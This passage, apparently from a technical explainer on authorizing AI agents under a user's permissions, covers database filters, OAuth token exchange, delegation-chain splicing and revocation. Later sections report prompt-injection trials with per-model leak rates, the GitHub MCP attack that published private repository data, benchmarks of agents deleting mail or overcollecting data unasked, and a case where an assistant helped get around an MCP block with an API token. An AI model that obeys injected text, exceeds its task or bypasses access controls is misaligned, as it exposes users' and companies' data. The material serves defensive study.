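| Join with `JSON_TABLE` | looks up each hotel | 101 ms |
| Hotel numbers written into the query | reads the relevant ranges | 81 ms |

The 57-fold ratio between the first and third rows compares two ways to write the filter inside a view. It does not measure the overhead of checking permissions, since both queries apply the same filter and returned the same result. It also does not compare the views with the mandatory query path.

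The team took these measurements on a read-only copy of one company's MySQL 8.0 database while it was also serving real traffic. They used the largest indexed table and an artificial list of three hotels, and alternated between the queries so that changes in traffic would affect them all. An earlier test, which ran each query in a separate block, wrongly made the `JSON_TABLE` version look faster than the version with hotel numbers written directly into the query. The measurements did not involve a language model; the paper's 373 agent trials were a separate experiment.

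The remedy works only on tables with an index on the hotel number. About a fifth of the tables the tools could access had no such index, so every version read the whole table. The ratio will differ in other databases, but the cause applies to any company that passes a user's permissions to MySQL as a list. Ana's company could avoid the problem by storing the permissions in an indexed table, as in the PostgreSQL example, and joining to it.

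The production module writes the hotel numbers directly into its queries, but they were still slow. A query for three hotels took 452 ms, compared with 65 ms when filtering only by hotel number. A condition that excludes deleted records accounted for 346 of the extra 387 ms, and the database had no index covering both that condition and the hotel number. Between 10 and 15 hotels, MySQL switched to a different index, and the query time rose from about 1 second to 10.

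The query written in the style of the views had no such jump and took about 1.5 seconds for 20 hotels. In this system, the safer design was also faster for users with many hotels. Baig and colleagues think a combined index would remove most of the module's delay, but couldn't test this on a read-only copy.

### How a shared connection can lose the user

Row-level security depends on the database connection having the correct user ID, and connection pooling can leave the wrong one in place. Suppose the finance director's request sets `app.user_id` to the director's ID, finishes and returns its connection to the pool. Ana's request then gets that connection. If the invoice service doesn't set the ID again, the database applies the director's permissions and returns invoice 7311.

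The SQL is correct in this case, and Baig and colleagues warn that the audit log would not show the problem. They ruled out pooling for this reason and opened a new connection for every request. Opening each connection took 638 ms, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Their connection ran through a VPN to a private network, so a service next to its database would lose much less time. After measuring the delay, they concluded that they should reconsider pooling, with a reset each time a request takes a connection.

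In PostgreSQL, the service can tie the user ID to a single transaction:

```
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.user_id = 'ana';
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = 7311;
COMMIT;
```

The setting ends with the transaction. If the code handling a later request doesn't set the ID, its query fails or returns no rows, and the programmer will notice the fault without anyone seeing the wrong invoices.

### How a shared search index can lose the user

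Agents often search for information without naming a record. If Ana asks which suppliers charge penalties for late payment, the model might call `search_invoices("late payment penalties")`. To answer such questions, a company usually builds a search index in advance. An indexing program reads all 10,000 invoices under its own service account, which is a proper use of such an account, and stores their text in a form that is quick to search.

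The index is then a second copy of the invoices, outside the invoice service's control. If the search tool uses one account for everybody, it can return a passage from invoice 7311 to Ana. The invoice service would have refused her, but it never receives the request.

One solution is to search first and then ask the invoice service which results Ana can read. This uses current permissions, but it can leave her with few or no results. She can read 4 per cent of the invoices, so if her permissions are unrelated to the search topic, she will be able to read an average of 0.4 of the ten best results. The tool would have to check about 250 results to find ten she can read.

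The other solution is to store the permitted users or groups with each passage and have the search engine consider only passages that the token's subject may read. Ana then gets ten useful results straight away. However, the index holds a copy of the permissions, which can be out of date. If it updates every night and Ana loses access to an invoice at 10:00, she can still find its text until that night's update.

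Using both methods adds little work. The search engine filters by its stored permissions, and the tool then checks the ten remaining results with the invoice service. Invoices that Ana gained access to during the day will be missing until the next update, but she won't see any that she has lost access to. The tool must finish these checks before it gives any text to the model, because telling the model to ignore a passage doesn't remove it from the model's input.

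If the agent saves its answer to the finance director's question and reuses it when Ana asks the same question, she may learn the contents of invoices that no service would have shown her. The agent's host should store saved answers under the user's ID, taken from the token, as an MCP server does with handles.

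## What happens when agents call other agents or the user has left?

Companies also use orchestrating agents, which split a task into parts and hand them to more specialised agents. Some tasks continue after the user has logged off. In both cases the invoice service must still determine whose permissions apply to a request, but the token it receives is separated from Ana's login by more steps or more time.

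### Ana's request through two agents

Suppose Ana asks her company's office agent to prepare her for a call with a supplier. The office agent reads her calendar itself and passes a question about invoice 212 to a finance agent, which calls the invoice service.

A model writes the text the two agents send each other, so Ana's identity has to go in a separate token alongside the message. This takes two exchanges.

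In the first, the office agent's host sends the authorization server Ana's token as the subject token and its own token as the actor token. It receives a token for the finance agent:

```
{
  "aud": "finance-agent",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "finance.ask",
  "act": { "sub": "office-agent" }
}
```

The finance agent's host then sends this token as the subject token, with its own as the actor token, and receives one for the invoice service:

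```
{
  "aud": "invoice-service",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "finance-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "office-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` names the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. The invoice service can look up Ana's access to invoice 212 and apply the company's rules for the finance agent, but it may use the office agent's identity only for logging, because RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as "informational only". If the company doesn't want the office agent to start invoice requests, the authorization server should refuse the first exchange, when it can still authenticate the office agent directly.

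Adding agents doesn't change the result for invoice 7311. The subject is Ana after every exchange, so the invoice service refuses the request.

### What the nested claims don't prove

In February 2026, Chiradeep sent the OAuth mailing list a write-up called *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. It warns that a compromised agent could combine a subject token from one task with an actor token from another. Each token would be valid on its own, and RFC 8693 doesn't require the authorization server to check that they belong together, so the server would sign a new token for a delegation that nobody had authorised.

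For example, a compromised office agent might send the authorization server Ana's token together with a token from the payroll agent, which has only worked for Ben. The server would issue a new token with Ana as the subject, the payroll agent as the current actor and the office agent as the earlier actor. The signature would prove that the server issued the token, but not that the office agent had permission to hand Ana's work to the payroll agent.

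A compromised office agent can misuse Ana's token even without splicing, but splicing also lets it present a different current actor, which might pass rules that the office agent fails, and put a false history in the logs. Splicing doesn't give the agent another user's rights, so the invoice service still limits it to Ana's 400 invoices.

The write-up's most serious scenario involves a platform that stores data for many companies. A spliced token has one company as its subject and another company's agent as its current actor. If the storage service selects data by the subject alone, the agent can read the first company's files. The service can prevent this by also checking whether the current actor may access that company's data.

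The write-up's claim that the spliced delegation "never actually occurred" is somewhat overstated. In one of the ways it describes to obtain the second credential, the other agent logs in and willingly hands over its token, so the two agents did cooperate, though without permission. The argument is also based on the text of the standard, and the write-up reports no test on a real authorization server.

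Chiradeep cited a vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra ID as a precedent for splicing. Lombardo replied that it had two other causes: actor tokens were wrapped in an unsigned token, and the service didn't check that the actor token came from the organisation whose data it was being used to access. Chiradeep agreed that the connection was weaker than first claimed. Their discussion therefore gives no confirmed case of splicing, but Chiradeep doesn't know of any mainstream authorization server that checks for it.

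The rule that earlier actors are informational doesn't fully resolve the concern, because investigators use logs to decide which agent caused a problem. A false history can mislead them even if no service uses it for access decisions. Lombardo agreed that chains of actors need a standard, but wanted it in a separate document from the one on token exchange. He also noted that a full chain reveals past interactions, which a company may not want to disclose.

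### Checking each handover

Ayesha Dissanayaka, co-author of the draft on approving a named agent, suggested a check that would stop the simplest splice. In her exchange with Chiradeep, the proposed rule is:

`audience of the subject token = subject of the actor token`

In Ana's second exchange, the subject token's audience and the actor token's subject are both `finance-agent`, so the server can continue. In the spliced request, the audience is `office-agent` but the actor token's subject is `payroll-agent`, so the server refuses.

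Chiradeep considers this the right basis but identifies several gaps:

- The office agent could first request a token with the payroll agent as its audience. The server must therefore also check whether the office agent may hand Ana's work to the payroll agent, using `may_act` or another policy.
- A token with several audiences could match several agents, and a token with no audience can't be matched to any.
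- The server needs a list connecting each agent to its instances, which may have different identifiers.

Dissanayaka argues that an orchestrating agent often doesn't know in advance which other agents it will need. She therefore prefers to have the authorization server decide at each handover, with the user's approval where necessary, rather than use the simple method of listing every permitted agent in Ana's first token. This adds a request to each handover, and an outage at the authorization server would stop agents from passing work to one another.

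Chiradeep's write-up also proposes a signed receipt for each step. The receipt would record which agent delegated to which other agent, when, with what scope, and which server authorised it. Other services could verify the receipt later without contacting that server. Receipts improve the evidence but don't stop a bad exchange, because an authorization server that accepts mismatched tokens will also sign a receipt for the resulting delegation.

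Several drafts develop the idea of a verifiable history:

- *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) describes a chain of signed receipts recording which token issuer added each actor.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to preserve and validate the chain, including options that disclose only part of it. This could address Lombardo's concern about revealing past interactions.
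- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that `act` records only each actor's identity. They want each handover to preserve the user's original intent while limiting what the next agent may do.

A company with one authorization server may not need receipts, because the server can record every exchange and investigators can compare tokens with that record. Receipts are more useful when a request passes through several companies and no single server has the whole history.

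### A common way to describe the actor

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes consistent rules for `act` across different kinds of token. Each actor would need an issuer as well as an identifier, because two companies could both have an agent called `finance-agent`. The optional `sub_profile` field could classify the actor as an AI agent. If the field is missing, a service that applies different rules to people, agents and other software must treat the actor's type as unknown.

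For sensitive requests, McGuinness recommends checking the combination of the subject and the current actor. The invoice service would check both what Ana may read and whether the finance agent may act for her. The draft leaves that decision to each company. It also states that copying earlier actors into a new token doesn't mean the issuer has independently authenticated them, so the profile alone doesn't prevent splicing.

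### Transaction tokens inside one company

The invoice service may call several internal services, such as one for tax records and one for scanned documents. If it forwards Ana's access token to each of them, a compromised internal service can steal the token or change the invoice number.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token for this situation. The invoice service exchanges the incoming access token for a signed token that identifies Ana and the purpose of the transaction. The signed token can also contain details of the request, such as invoice number 212. Internal services pass the same token along and verify it before doing any work. The token normally lasts minutes or less.

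If a compromised service changes the number in the request to 7311, the other services can detect the mismatch with the signed transaction token. But the number in the token originally came from the model, so if the model supplied 7311, the token would preserve it just as reliably. The invoice service must therefore check Ana's access before it passes the request on.

### Crossing to another company

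Ana's finance agent may also need a delivery record from the supplier's system. The supplier has a separate authorization server, which can't simply accept an access token from Ana's company.

Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with the `jwt-bearer` grant that Microsoft also uses. For Ana's request, the flow would be:

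1. The finance agent's host sends Ana's token to her company's authorization server. It requests an authorization grant for the supplier's authorization server.
2. Her company's server returns a short-lived, signed grant. In the draft's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds.
3. The host presents the grant to the supplier's authorization server, which verifies the signature and identifies Ana's account there.
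4. The supplier's authorization server issues an access token for its delivery service.
5. The delivery service checks whether Ana may read the requested record.

Ana may have a different username at each company, so either authorization server can translate her identifier. The supplier's server must refuse the request if it can't identify her, so that the finance agent can't reach the supplier with a valid grant that no longer represents a known user.

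The draft recommends naming only one authorization server in the grant's audience, so that the supplier can't reuse the grant at a third company. Her company's server can also remove information the supplier doesn't need. The two companies still have to agree on what the remaining claims mean, because the draft doesn't define a common format for the translated information.

*OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a draft that connects this flow to transaction tokens. An internal service could exchange its transaction token for a grant to use at a partner company. The authorization server would remove internal details, and the transaction token would never leave the company.

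#### What the identity assertion grant adds

Identity chaining leaves many choices open. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines ID-JAG, a more specific version for applications that already trust the same login service. The client exchanges proof of the user's login, such as an OpenID Connect ID token, for a grant, which it then presents to the other application's authorization server.

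The grant identifies the user, the client and the intended authorization server. The company's login service decides whether to issue the grant, so the company can manage connections between applications centrally. The second application's authorization server decides whether to accept the grant and which scopes to give. The user doesn't have to approve access again at the second application.

MCP's extension for company-managed access uses ID-JAG in this way to obtain tokens for MCP servers, though not for the upstream APIs behind them.

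ID-JAG also doesn't specify how to describe a chain of agents. According to McGuinness, it accepts an actor token but leaves the token's validation and the resulting `act` claim to other specifications. The Actor Profile would supply the rules for both.

#### How close the drafts are to becoming standards

The drafts are at very different stages, so a company shouldn't assume that its authorization server supports all of them:

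| Draft | Version date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining | 19 July 2026 | approved by the IETF's steering group; in the RFC Editor's queue |
| Transaction tokens | 30 July 2026 | working group consensus; submission to the steering group planned for December 2026 |
| ID-JAG | 21 May 2026 | working group document; expiry date 22 November 2026 |
| Actor Profile | 30 April 2026 | individual proposal; expiry date 1 November 2026 |
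| Verifiable actor chains | 15 June 2026 | individual proposal; expiry date 17 December 2026 |
| Delegation Chain | 6 June 2026 | individual proposal; expiry date 8 December 2026 |

Identity chaining is the safest choice for new work between companies. The proposals for verifiable histories compete with one another, and a company that adopts one now may have to replace it.

### Agents that continue after the user has left

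Suppose Ana asks the finance agent to check every night for two weeks whether the supplier has corrected invoice 212, then logs off. The agent's access token expires after five minutes, so the agent needs a way to get a new one for each nightly check.

#### Refresh tokens

Token exchange doesn't normally return a refresh token, which a client can use to get new access tokens. Under RFC 8693, one can be issued when the client must keep working without the user present, and deployments should document when clients should expect one.

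The finance agent's host can store the refresh token and use it each night to get a new access token. Each new access token has Ana as its subject, so the invoice service applies the same checks as when she was logged in. The host must protect the refresh token, because a thief who could use it would have access for much longer than five minutes.

Chiradeep warns that a refresh request doesn't include the original subject and actor tokens. The authorization server might therefore renew the access token after Ana has withdrawn her approval. Chiradeep recommends checking the original delegation again at every refresh. The company should also set an end date for the access, since Ana asked for only two weeks of checks.

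#### Stored approval

The authorization server could instead store Ana's approval, including the agent, the permitted operation and the end date. Each night, the finance agent would authenticate as itself and request a new token to act for Ana. The server would check the stored approval before issuing one. The agent would then have no refresh token to protect, and an administrator could see and cancel the approval in one place.

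Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow something similar for scheduled tasks inside a company. A service with no incoming user token can request a transaction token for itself or for a particular user. It may identify that user in a token it signs itself.

This could be dangerous if the service can choose any user. A compromised scheduling service could request tokens for Ana, Ben and the finance director, which would give it much the same access as a broad service account. The transaction token service should issue Ana's token only if a separate record shows that she, or an administrator with authority over her work, approved this task.

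#### Access at another company

For access across companies, Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise the second company not to issue refresh tokens. If the supplier issued one, the finance agent could keep accessing the supplier's system after Ana's company had revoked her access. The agent should instead return to her company's authorization server for a new grant, which the company can refuse.

The rules in an earlier version of ID-JAG, which Lombardo quoted to Chiradeep, follow the same approach. If the grant has expired, the client requests another with the user's ID token. If the ID token has expired too, the client may renew it with a refresh token from the company's login service. If that also fails, the client should ask the user to log in again.

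*Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes another credential for requests that pass between applications sharing a login service. The credential would carry evidence of the existing delegation, so the authorization server could issue another grant without making Ana log in again.

### Revoking access along a chain

After a single token exchange, a revoked permission may keep working until the new token expires. In a chain of exchanges, access can continue much longer, depending on what the authorization server checks each time.

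Suppose her original token lasts until 11:00 and every exchanged token lasts five minutes. Ana withdraws her approval at 10:01. If the authorization server checks only signatures and expiry times, this can happen:

1. At 10:59, the office agent exchanges Ana's token for one that lasts until 11:04.
2. At 11:03, the finance agent exchanges that token for an invoice token that lasts until 11:08.
3. The invoice service accepts the token until 11:08, over an hour after Ana withdrew her approval.

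If the server checks her approval at every exchange, it refuses the request at 10:59. The last invoice token issued before she withdrew her approval expires by 10:06. Short lifetimes therefore work best when the server checks the approval at each exchange. The server could also prevent a new token from outlasting the one it replaces.

Lombardo told Chiradeep about three ways to stop a token before it expires. In introspection, the resource server checks with the authorization server whether the token is still active, which can add a network call to each request. Services can also download a status list to see which tokens have been revoked, but a stored copy may be out of date. The Shared Signals Framework lets one service notify others of a security event.

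These methods don't by themselves link Ana's withdrawal of approval to every token obtained from her original token. The authorization server has to record which tokens came from the original, or check that her approval still stands whenever a service queries a token's status. Otherwise it may revoke Ana's original token and still report the invoice token as active.

For situations that require immediate revocation, DeCock recommends watching the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines notifications for events such as a revoked session. The OpenID Foundation scheduled a member vote, ending on 10 October 2026, on a profile to make CAEP products work together. Until a company's products support such notifications, tokens that expire after five minutes and a check at each exchange are a reasonable minimum.

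### When permissions change during a task

A user's permissions can change while the agent's token remains valid. Suppose the finance agent is checking 20 of Ana's invoices and has read 12 when an administrator removes her access to the other eight. If the invoice service looks up her permissions for every request, it refuses the remaining reads. The agent could keep reading until the token expired if the service relied on a list of records in the token instead.

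The agent should report that it completed only 12 checks. Revocation doesn't remove the text of the 12 invoices from the model's input or memory, so the host may need to delete stored results if Ana is no longer allowed to see them.

Permissions can also grow. If Ana becomes finance director halfway through the two weeks, checking the agent's calls against her current permissions could give it access to all 10,000 invoices. That access would be within her rights, but neither she nor the company may have intended it for an old task. It would be sensible to ask her to approve the task again after she changes roles.

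If Ana leaves the company, its authorization server should stop issuing tokens for her. The nightly check will then fail. The company can assign the task to another employee or discontinue it. Switching automatically to a service identity would keep the task running but remove the limits set by Ana's permissions.

### When no user stands behind a call

Some work belongs to the company from the start and should run under a service identity. Examples are compiling the nightly list of overdue invoices and matching every incoming bank payment to an invoice. The agent that matches payments needs the same access when Ana is on holiday, and it would make little sense to stop its work if she resigned.

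A useful test is whether the company wants the task to continue, with the same access, after the person who set it up leaves. Payment matching passes this test, but the nightly check that Ana requested for her own work does not. The company should give the payment agent only the permissions it needs for matching and should control who can read its results. Otherwise, Ana could read the agent's report and learn about an invoice she isn't allowed to open.

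An agent doesn't gain an employee's rights when it receives a message with that employee's name on it. If the payment agent receives an e-mail that appears to come from the finance director, it should ask the director to log in and make a request with delegated rights, rather than send the director private invoices under its own account.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a proposed extension of transaction tokens, lets a token omit its `principal` field when an agent works independently. This is more accurate than inventing a user account for work that has no user. But services must still check access when the user is missing. The payment agent needs its own permission for each record, and an agent working for Ana must not be able to get broader access by removing her name.

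## What can an agent still do wrong within the user's own permissions?

Ana asks her agent when invoice 212 is due, and the model also requests invoice 305. Invoice 305 is from a different supplier and is irrelevant to her question, but it is one of the 400 she may read. The invoice service verifies the token, confirms that she has permission to read invoice 305, and returns the invoice.

| Invoice | Needed for Ana's question | Ana may read it | Result under Ana's rights |
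|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | yes | yes | returned |
| 305 | no | yes | returned |
| 7311 | no | no | refused |

The service can't check the second column, because neither the token nor the tool call contains Ana's question. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was asked to read `inventory.csv` and summarize it. The model requested `payroll.csv`, and the server returned it because the token allowed the model to read either file.

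Baig and colleagues explain why a check that works for ordinary software gives less protection here. In an ordinary program, the source code determines which record a request names, so users get only what they are entitled to and asked for. When a model chooses the record, the second limit disappears. In their hotel system, a misled agent can then reach

`Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over every t in E(p)`

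Here p is the user, E(p) is the set of hotels the user may access, and Rows(t) is hotel t's data. The agent can access all the data that the user can, however small the task.

A misled agent acting for Ana could still reach 400 invoices, which is 96 per cent fewer than it could reach with a service account that can read all 10,000. The check doesn't limit which invoices an agent acting for the finance director could reach, because the director may read every one.

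A user's permissions may also be broader than the company intended. Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Copilot, reads only data that the user may already view. But old sharing settings, public links and oversized groups can open more files to employees than anyone meant to, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, says in the article that permission systems relied on effort to deter curious people, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired". He has a commercial interest, but his point about effort is sound. If someone shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company five years ago, an employee might never have found it by hand, but an agent's search is much more likely to turn it up.

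A series of permitted reads can also reveal something more sensitive than any single record does. One invoice shows what one supplier charged once, while all 400 could show the prices that every supplier in Ana's area has agreed to. Surapani and colleagues name limits on this kind of aggregation as one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents, along with enforcement while the agent is running.

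### An experiment with three tool designs

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials to find out whether the design of a tool changes what an agent reaches within its user's entitlement. Each agent received a hotel operations task for a user who was entitled to three hotels but was working in one. Only the tool server held the database credentials. The team compared three designs:

- **Validated argument.** The model fills in `hotel_id`, and the server verifies that the user is entitled to that hotel.
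- **No argument.** The tool has no `hotel_id`, and the server takes the hotel from the session.
- **Argument with a prompt rule.** The tool is the same as in the first design, but the agent has a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any text asking it to.

Besides a harmless control, the team used three kinds of request. The first was a plausible business request for the same figures from another hotel, for comparison. The second was a fake privileged system command in the user's message. The third was an indirect prompt injection, with the instruction in a guest note that the tool returned. The team counted a trial as a leak if any tool result contained a row from a hotel other than the working one. They determined this from the server's log, not the agent's account.

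The eight model configurations came from five providers. With the validated argument, they leaked in these proportions of trials:

| Model | Plausible request | False directive | Guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
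| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

In the plausible-request trials, the agents tried to read another hotel's data 26 times, and the server allowed it every time. The three GPT-5.6 tiers, which accounted for the other 15 trials, never tried. The server would have allowed them to read the data too, because the user was entitled to it.

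These 26 disclosures may not have been wrong. The user asked for the comparison and had access to both hotels, so many companies would expect the agent to comply. Baig and colleagues chose an ordinary request to show that neither the model nor the server can determine whether such a comparison is legitimate. Several agents mentioned a concern about authorization but supplied the data anyway. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance, but included the other hotel's figures in the same answer.

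The guest-note trials are closer to the danger Ana's agent faces from a supplier's PDF, because the instruction comes from outside and the user never asked for the data. Only 9 of 66 trials leaked data, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This rate is lower than 26 out of 26, but it is better evidence of harm.

The table also shows that a model's result on one test is a poor predictor of its results on others. Claude Opus 5 resisted every injection but complied with every plausible request. GPT-5.4 mini followed every false directive but ignored every guest note, while the newer GPT-5.6 models refused both. If a company switched its agent from one of these models to another, its exposure could change greatly even if its own code stayed the same.

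### Removing the argument or adding a prompt rule

Both remedies seem to work in the trials. With the prompt rule, none of 33 plausible-request trials leaked data. Without the argument, the server never accepted a call naming another hotel in 56 such trials, though at least 24 of the agents tried to get another hotel's data. Twelve of the 56 trials still leaked data because the test had left the data that set the agent's scope writable.

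The two results are different kinds of evidence. When the tool has no `hotel_id` argument, its published description has no field for another hotel's number, and the server rejects the call if a client adds the argument anyway. This follows from the server's code, so it holds even for untested models.

The prompt rule leaves the argument in place, and the server would still grant a request for another hotel. The rule works only if the model follows it, and the model receives it in the same input as the attacker's text. The zero leaks in 33 trials are therefore an estimate of how these models behave. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true leak rate could be as high as 10 per cent. More trials would narrow the estimate but couldn't guarantee that a model will always follow the rule.

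Even the 10 per cent bound is too favourable to the rule, because 15 of the 33 trials used the GPT-5.6 tiers, which had already declined without it. The other 18 used Claude Opus 5, which leaked every time without the rule, so the rule clearly changed its behaviour. Counting only the Claude trials, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 18 per cent. The team never tried the rule on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that had followed every false directive.

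The paper's injection trials with the two remedies have the same weakness. None of the 108 trials leaked, but all used Claude Opus 5 or the GPT-5.6 tiers, which had also resisted the same injections without either remedy. The argument for removing `hotel_id` doesn't depend on these trials.

#### When removing the argument helps

Removing the argument keeps an agent in one hotel only if the session specifies one hotel, as it did in the experiment. In the production system, the filter admits every hotel listed in the user's token. Baig and colleagues state that their security goal is to confine the agent to the user's entitlement, which may cover more than the one hotel intended for a session. A manager of 20 hotels would need some way to select one before the agent starts work. If the model makes that selection through another tool, the hotel again depends on the model's output.

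The method also suits some arguments better than others. Suppose Ana's 400 invoices belong to three branches of the company. She could select a branch in the accounts application, which would record her choice in the session, and the agent's tools would need no `branch` argument. The invoice number is harder to remove. The application can supply it if Ana opens invoice 212 and clicks a button to ask about it, but if she types a question about late suppliers, the model has to decide which invoices to read.

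#### How much weight the experiment can bear

The paper is a preprint about a single hotel management system, and three of its four authors work for the company that runs it. Some groups are small, with three plausible-request trials for GPT-5.4 mini and three for Gemini 3.1 Pro under the validated argument. The team didn't test every model with every design, and the three GPT-5.6 tiers belong to one model generation from one provider. The rates for individual models are therefore rough, and there is little reason to expect the same figures in accounting or medicine. The finding about the server needs much less evidence, because a service that checks only entitlement will grant any request the user is entitled to make.

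### Overreach without an attacker

Two larger benchmarks tested whether agents stay within a task when nothing blocks them from going beyond it. Both count an action as overreach if it exceeds what the user asked for, even if the user's permissions allow it. Checking Ana's permissions would therefore stop some of these actions, but not the ones she is allowed to take herself.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent to suggest e-mails to archive or delete. The agent supplies a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. The mailbox belongs to the user, so an access check would have allowed every action. The team collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. They ran each task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in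 three agent frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total.

Agents did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2 per cent of the runs. The rate was almost the same at low and high reasoning effort (19.3 and 19.1 per cent). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6 per cent of runs when the pressure to do so came from a malicious injection, and 23.5 per cent when it came from ordinary circumstances in the work. A company that defends only against injected instructions would miss many of these failures.

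Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. This is a correlation, so consulting the user may not have caused the difference.

The benchmark figure does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. The tasks come from cases in which an agent had already gone too far, and each includes some pressure to do so again. Most everyday tasks probably have less of that pressure. But the benchmark can also undercount overstepping, because it includes only the unauthorised actions that its designers specified for each task.

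Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found much higher rates. Each of their 648 tasks can be completed by a permitted route but also offers a tempting shortcut that goes beyond the task. In one example, an agent drafting a follow-up e-mail already has the contact record it needs, but it also queries the private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. If the user can't open the manager's mailbox, a check against the user's permissions prevents that search. The user may well have access to the customer history, though, in which case that query is wrong only because the task doesn't need it.

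In 25,207 runs across 13 models, with no attacker involved, nearly every model's most common form of overreach was collecting too much data. It usually happened in the early or middle part of a run, while the agent was gathering context. The models that completed at least 90 per cent of their tasks overreached in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. The overreach was mostly unnecessary, because for 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without it.

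Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overreach in practice. The high rate is partly due to how they chose the tasks. They tried each task eight times with two models and normally accepted it only if at least two runs took a forbidden shortcut. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest overreach rate in the main results.

Benchmark results differ on whether more capable models overstep more. Cao and colleagues found that they did, although some of the low rates came from models that did little. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, overstepped in 3 per cent of runs but completed only 27 per cent of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping, but three of their four models completed about 95 per cent of tasks, which left little variation to compare. Neither result gives a company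 reason to expect that a more capable model will solve the problem.

### How permitted actions become a disclosure

A needless read does limited damage if the text reaches only Ana, who could have opened the invoice herself. It becomes serious when the agent can also send the text somewhere else.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates this with GitHub, a site where programmers store code in public or private repositories. The company set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the company posted one containing instructions for an agent. The account's user then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected through GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published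 it in a proposed change to the public one. The information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the attack didn't rely on a bug in the MCP server. The agent could read the private repositories because it was working with the user's account. An object-level check would have approved each call, since the user was allowed to read those repositories and write to the public one, but the harm came from doing both in sequence.

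By default, the application asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users allow them all. The company used demonstration data, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not that anyone has suffered it. Invariant Labs also sells a product to defend against such attacks.

Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* identifies three conditions that make such a theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Ana's agent meets the first two when it reads invoices and suppliers' PDFs, and the third if it can send e-mail. A planted instruction could then make the agent send invoice 305 to a competitor of that supplier, using only Ana's permissions.

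Willison was writing about EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain data from a user's session without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since fixed it, and *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that analysts found no sign that it had been used in a real attack.

#### Cases without an attack

A later Copilot fault involved no outsider. From January 2026, a software error let Copilot's chat summarise e-mails labelled confidential, even though companies had set rules to exclude them. The e-mails were in users' own drafts and sent items. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* dates the discovery to 21 January and the start of the repair to early February. Microsoft told Windows Report (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*) that nobody gained access to information they weren't already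 authorised to see, and that its access controls "remained intact".

Both claims can be true, and the companies still had reason to complain. They had decided that employees could read certain messages but Copilot shouldn't process them. Only a separate rule for the agent can enforce that decision, and here the rule failed.

The distinction matters more when the model runs on another company's computers, because whatever a tool returns then leaves the user's organisation. Baig and colleagues treated their experiment as a transfer of data to the model providers, and in later trials they replaced hotel names and reservation numbers with aliases.

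TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a case of this kind reported by NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product detected it. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file containing an access token it needed, but the file also held production passwords and credentials for other systems. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. NordLayer has an interest in publicising such incidents. The account doesn't suggest that anyone misused the passwords, but the engineer's company would still have to replace them all.

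In a second NordLayer case, a company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from some internal documentation. The employee asked whether creating an API token would offer another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. Such a token may identify only the employee, in which case any stricter rules for agents would not apply.

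## How can the user's rights be narrowed to the task?

The invoice service returns invoice 305 to Ana's agent because Ana may read it. To refuse it, the service needs another limit that covers only what her question requires. If T is the set of operations and records that the task permits, the service can check both:

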